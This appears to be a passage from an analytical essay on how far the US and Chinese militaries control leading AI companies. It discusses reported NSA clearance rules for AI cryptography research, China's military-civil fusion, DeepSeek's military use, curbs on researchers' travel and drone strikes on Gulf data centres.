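In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads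 like a mild objection to the NSA's request, but it doesn't show that the companies refused it.

The request has no known legal force. Reuters' two sources said the NSA was considering much stricter rules and had shared them with the companies. Under those rules, people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography, the NSA would see any important finding first, and companies would have to limit how their customers could use AI for cryptography. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

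If they became compulsory, a defence agency, the NSA, would decide who may do this research and have a large say in who may use it. That would amount to most of what military control means, but only in this field. The NSA would not decide which models the companies train. But models get better at code-breaking partly by getting better at mathematics in general, so the agency might be unable to control code-breaking work without supervising the rest of model development.

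Foreign theft is part of the reason. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. But the NSA would probably want to keep such findings quiet even if China had no spies, because criminals could exploit them too. A clearance requirement, however, screens people for foreign ties, so fear of spies explains it better than fear of the models does.

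The NSA also has interests of its own, because an agency that reads other people's messages gains from knowing about a weakness before anyone else does. But on 2 December it warned the public and urged everyone to switch to newer encryption, which it would not have done if it only wanted to exploit the discovery.

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court over two uses of its models, yet it reportedly accepted the NSA's request without a public fight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens and who sees the results. Companies evidently hand over authority more readily when they agree that the danger is real. The US government failed to control encryption in the 1990s, but many of the companies and programmers involved thought the controls were a mistake.

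### China's military and its AI companies

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces, universities and private companies to share research and technology. Its aims were economic growth and a more modern army. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017, the year China's national AI plan applied it to AI. The policy came years before the current race to build powerful AI, so threats against AI projects cannot have caused it. American chip export controls have since given Chinese officials more reason to suspect that the United States wants to hold China back.

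China's army buys from the civilian economy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but newer suppliers with no reported state ownership also won many contracts.

In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, the company whose cheap and capable model had startled American investors in January. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. An American official had told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services.

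Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an army unit or its contractor can run them without asking the company. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore does not show that the company helped. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had earlier downloaded a model from Meta, an American company, and built a military tool on it. Military use of a model is very weak evidence that the military controls its developer. The Pentagon's contracts with American companies are likewise very weak evidence that it controls them.

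Travel limits are better evidence for the argument about threats. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might give away secrets, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive whom Canada had held for nearly three years at Washington's request. In March *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was keeping some employees' passports.

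In this case, fear of foreign governments led directly to more control over the people who build AI, but the fear was of leaks and arrests rather than attacks on data centres. It is unclear how far the intelligence services were responsible for the advice, and telling researchers where they may go on holiday involves much less control than telling them what to work on.

China's intelligence services could demand much more. A 2017 law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese AI company that refused to hand over a model would have far less hope of winning in court than Anthropic had. The law allows the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, to demand this cooperation, but little is publicly known about what it has asked AI companies to do.

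China's civilian internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, handles most approvals of new products. Since August 2023, companies have had to put many chatbots and similar services through a security assessment and register them with the regulator before offering them to the public. The police ministry was one of the seven agencies that issued the rules, but the regulator is mainly concerned with political content. The US check, by contrast, is voluntary, and a defence agency grades the test.

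### How private are China's laboratories?

The leading Chinese developers are still private-sector companies. DeepSeek belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who funded it through his hedge fund. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, and Moonshot has raised money from venture investors. Zhipu, whose investors include several local governments, and its rival MiniMax both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

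The Chinese state can influence AI companies without buying them. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, which let it appoint a director. Local governments offer cheap land and electricity, and the regulator can refuse to register a product. Civilian officials and the Communist Party hold these powers, so it would be hard to tell whether a takeover was military. If Xi ordered DeepSeek to work for the army, for example, he would still make the decisions even though the generals would get the models.

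Chinese officers are not obviously gaining power either. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general. An army can receive more and better AI while its commanders become less secure in their posts, much as Russia's armed forces received more money while the FSB arrested a deputy defence minister.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

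Iran's attacks in 2026 made the physical danger to data centres much less hypothetical. In March, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. These sites ran ordinary online services, and Iran hit them as part of a war it was already fighting, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

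The attacks also show little about who takes charge afterwards. The Gulf states' armed forces were already shooting down Iranian drones and missiles over cities, ports and oil plants, so they did not need a new mandate to defend data centres too. It is unclear whether anyone else became responsible for guarding them.

### How close each country is to military control

As far as the public record shows, neither country's military controls its leading AI projects. American companies hire whom they like, choose which models to train and sell most of them to the public. The Defense Department has authority over its own use of AI. The NSA has some influence over model releases, perhaps a great deal, and has reportedly halted one line of research. The United States is fairly close to military control of AI work in code-breaking but still some way from it in other areas.

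China is harder to judge because its government could take control of AI work much faster than the American government could. No independent court would delay it, and the companies would be unlikely to complain in public. At present the state controls which AI services reach the public and some of the researchers' travel, and civilians seem to exercise most of that control. Chinese laboratories also still release free models that the American military can download, and the Chinese army would be unlikely to allow this if it were in charge of them.

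In the United States, the most telling change would be a clearance requirement that spread from cryptography to the training of advanced models in general. A law that let the NSA forbid a model's release would matter nearly as much, and so would using the Defense Production Act to make a company train or hand over a model. A Pentagon victory in the appeals court would matter less. Refusing the military's terms would become riskier, but companies that didn't want defence work could still turn it down.

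Signs from China would be less direct. Its best laboratories might stop publishing their models and papers, well-known researchers might stop appearing at conferences in China as well as abroad, or an official with a defence background might become a company's chairman. The first of these could happen for commercial reasons alone, since a company may want to stop giving its work away.

The NSA clearance rules under discussion in December 2026 followed discoveries that AI companies had made themselves. The rules would resemble the transfer of nuclear security to Iran's Revolutionary Guards after the explosion at Natanz if they took effect soon after the government caught a foreign spy inside an AI company.
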